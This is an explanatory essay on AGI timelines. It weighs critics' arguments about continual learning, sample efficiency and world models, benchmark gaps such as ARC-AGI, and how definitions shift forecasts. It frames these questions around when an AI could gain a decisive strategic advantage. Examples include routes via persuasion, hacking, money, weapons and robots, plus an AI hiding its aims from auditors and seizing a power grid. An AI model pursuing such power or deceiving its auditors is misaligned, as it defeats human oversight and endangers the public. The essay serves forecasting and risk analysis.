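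Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first post that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that AI could learn the same way through reinforcement learning. Current systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree. He also thought confusion and poor planning limited software agents more than an inability to learn on the job.

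One of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, reasoning that automated programming would speed up the research. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. His doubt is reasonable if research requires learning from experience. But inventors can build machines with abilities they lack themselves, as people who could not fly did when they built aircraft.

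People in the industry also disagree. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan suggests that a model could update its parameters more selectively if it can work out from context which task it is doing.

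In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still held that writing notes between sessions was not enough for AI to do whole jobs as well as people. This matters for dominance because a long campaign is more like a job than an exam. But notes can record a campaign's debts, promises and plans quite well, whereas playing the saxophone is a physical skill that is unusually hard to put into words. Notes would be less useful, though, for the feel for people that an experienced politician acquires.

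If the gap did close, AI could quickly become more dangerous. Patel expects copies of a model to pool what they learn in different jobs. He also expects the company with the best model to pull further ahead, because more users would help train it. He sees a new weakness too, since users might deliberately teach such a model something harmful.

### Few examples, original insight and world models

Critics also point out that AI needs far more examples than people do. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. He expects developers to work around the problem with more data and computing. He also expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns from examples as efficiently as the best humans.

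Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated whether an AI that learned 100 times more slowly than a person could be useful. One argued that it would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns in 5 or 10, which no employer would tolerate. That argument is convincing for a single office, but if 1,000 offices had the same task, each could provide one demonstration and copies of the AI could share what they learned. Sharing would not help with events that happen only once, such as a particular coup, so difficulty learning from few examples would hinder an AI most on unprecedented routes to a decisive strategic advantage.

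The same readers discussed whether language models can have original ideas rather than only extend familiar patterns. One said that models systematically fail at this. Another replied that originality is harder for people too, so models' difficulty with it does not show that current methods are inadequate. The best counterexamples come from mathematics, where an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But a new political strategy cannot be checked the way a proof can. Dominance may not require much originality, however. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and Nintil's robot company mostly does things that businesses already do.

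A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI needs better ones. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Recent models' low scores on pictures of chain reactions lend his view some support. But his claim concerns one method of building AI, and companies could adopt another.

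Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that AI companies cannot reach AGI just by making language models larger. His *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, written before GPT-4, mentions that he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029. Musk did not reply. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión. His prediction for 2029 could still prove right.

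Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies that even if AGI needs a new method, it may not be far off. The essay relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Its figures fit a formula in which the chance of another breakthrough within t years is t ÷ (t + s), where s is the number of years since the last one of that size. The design behind today's language models is nine years old, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and 50 per cent within nine. An advance as important as modern deep learning, which is now 16 years old, has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about five years.

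These numbers are fragile because they depend on which past discoveries the essay counts as landmarks and assume that one more breakthrough would be enough. But they do show that AI's need for a new idea doesn't by itself imply that AGI is decades away. A critic who draws that conclusion also needs a reason to think the idea will be slow to arrive.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, said that AI was about a decade away from what its promoters expected. He called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, Fortune (2025) reports. He said that AI agents "just don't work", complaining that they were not intelligent enough, handled images and other inputs poorly, had little or no working memory, and could not use computers reliably.

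Andrej Karpathy was using agents for 80 per cent of his coding by December, up from 20 per cent in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin could find no progress during that period on continual learning or world models, the advances critics had asked for (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). His best explanation is that more data and computing made models less likely to fail at each step, until delegating a clearly described task became quicker than doing it oneself.

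So agents became useful to programmers even though they still lacked one of the main abilities on Karpathy's list. Listing the faults of a system that doesn't work does not show which of them keep it from working. But Karpathy changed his mind only about programming, not about when AGI will arrive. He still found that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them and don't ask for clarification when confused. Those habits would do more harm in a secret campaign than in a program that somebody reviews.

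In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi agreed with Karpathy that calling 2025 the year of agents was premature and that improving agents would take a long time. That is compatible with what happened later, since a technology can become useful long before developers finish improving it.

### How long measured gaps lasted

The ARC-AGI tests give a fairly clear record of a gap closing, because they are meant to measure learning from few examples rather than stored knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require solvers to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all the games.

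| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (September 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | About 6 months |

Both later scores belong to GPT-6 Astra. The 95 per cent comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports the 62.7 per cent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The foundation used its standard supporting software, which allows a fair comparison between models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

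A forecast in March that this ability was years away, based on a score below 1 per cent, would have been wrong about how soon the score would rise but may still have been right about the ability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the original ARC-AGI-1, but a preview of it scored only 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so an almost perfect result on one test of learning from few examples did not carry over to another. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that rising scores partly reflect the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert examples aimed at particular skills.

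The difference between Astra's two scores also shows that supporting software can supply part of the ability a test measures. This is a reason for caution in judging whether the model itself learns as people do, but it matters less in judging whether an AI could gain power, because the AI could use the same software in a real campaign. The best check would be to test the model on a new kind of problem that nobody had trained it for.

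Forecasters have also been too cautious about software tasks. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts to predict the longest task that any AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

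Other gaps have lasted. "A Definition of AGI" gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, though the models came out more than two years apart. Progress on real research without human help also looks slow. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Human researchers rejected both papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Help Net Security reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention. According to Wiblin, AI managers also struggled to run a real café and a shop.

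Wiblin attributes this pattern to feedback. When a computer can check an answer, developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce those that succeed, so coding improves quickly. Few such checks exist for office politics or research judgement. This supports critics' case, because gaining power also provides little clear feedback, and the abilities it needs most may be among the slowest to improve. But by the same reasoning, slow progress in running shops is weak evidence about progress in hacking, where feedback is immediate.

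Patel accepts that AI has overcome several obstacles he once thought decisive, including general understanding, learning from a few examples in a prompt, and reasoning. He now concludes that jobs require more than he had realised, and he expects to find further missing abilities in 2030. Revising a definition after learning something is reasonable, but this history should also make people less confident that the current list is right.

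### How a definition changes the date

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. The table compares the July 2026 medians for both questions with the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics exam, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play | August 2028 |
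| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass a long Turing test with expert questioners, assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many subjects, and write working programs | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

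About 1,800 people had answered the first Metaculus question and 1,900 the second, so the four-year gap probably comes mostly from the criteria. One of the harder criteria, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, requires the system to control suitable robotic hardware and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. An AI trying to buy companies would not need this skill, since it could pay someone to do the assembly, but the test is far too easy for an AI trying to do without human labour, which would need a great deal more.

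The list can also be too lenient. Metaculus accepts a single successful demonstration of the car assembly, but a factory needs robots that work all day. Neither list includes keeping a secret or beating an opponent.

The institute's definition requires no physical work, yet its median forecast is about 18 years later than the median for the definition that includes a robot. Part of the reason must be that "every occupation" is a strict standard. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and executives would not meet it if it were a mediocre therapist. The two forecasts also came from different people, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

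The 2050 figure also applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's view.

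On average, the same experts gave about a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will have had an impact comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, well above the 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of these experts think AI could transform the world before it meets the definition of AGI.

Forecast dates can also get later while test scores improve. In August 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved back 16 months, to August 2028, although models had improved enormously. One possible reason is that somebody has to run the required tests on a single system, and AI companies have little interest in doing so. If so, the forecast depends partly on when someone will run the tests.

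### Why enough abilities could come before or after every ability

A date for every ability on a list is the date of the slowest one. An AI has enough abilities for dominance when it completes the fastest open route, which may leave out the slowest abilities entirely. In the invented world with three routes, suppose AI acquires the abilities and resources in these years:

- Persuasion and hacking in 2027.
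- Money and hired labour in 2029.
- Planning in 2032.
- Weapons research in 2036.
- Robots in 2045.

Every route requires planning, so the money route is not complete until 2032. The weapons route is complete in 2036 and the robot route in 2045.

| Situation | AI has every ability on the list | AI has enough for some route |
|---|---|---|
| All routes are open | 2045 | 2032 |
| Governments close the money route | 2045 | 2036 |
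| Opponents are so good that every route requires a level of planning AI reaches only in 2050 | 2045 | 2050 |

In the last row, AI has every listed ability five years before it has enough ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the list requires only adequate planning, which is useless against the AI's opponents. The same would happen if the list left out something necessary, such as a secure place to run. Even after the AI has the abilities it needs, it may take years to turn them into money, allies or weapons.

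One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that an AI that still needed people to teach it new tasks could automate 90 per cent of intellectual work but could not improve itself and take over the world. Another asked why an AI that failed at only 1 per cent of tasks should be unable to improve itself. The answer depends on which tasks make up the 1 per cent. Being unable to discuss *Hamlet* would hardly matter, but an AI that could not learn from a failed experiment might not be able to do AI research at all.

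### What a useful forecast would specify

A forecast about dominance should specify a route, the abilities it requires, the level required of each, and the strength of the opponents. "AI will match humans by 2035" specifies none of these. A better question is whether, by 2035, an AI could run a large company for two years without its managers correcting it, hide its aims from auditors who use equally capable AI, and then take control of a country's power grid despite active resistance. Forecasters could estimate the probability of each part given success at the earlier ones.

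METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, used a similar approach for a different subject. Their survey asked eight experts and ten highly accurate forecasters how fast AI would progress and what would happen to society in certain hypothetical scenarios. Questions like these separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about the consequences.

That separation matters even when two people give the same final number. Suppose Maria thinks AI has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the abilities for a route by 2035, but only a 5 per cent chance of then beating prepared opponents. Tom gives 10 per cent and 30 per cent. Both put the overall risk on that route at 3 per cent. If a new model turned out to have all the abilities, Maria's estimate should rise to 5 per cent and Tom's to 30.
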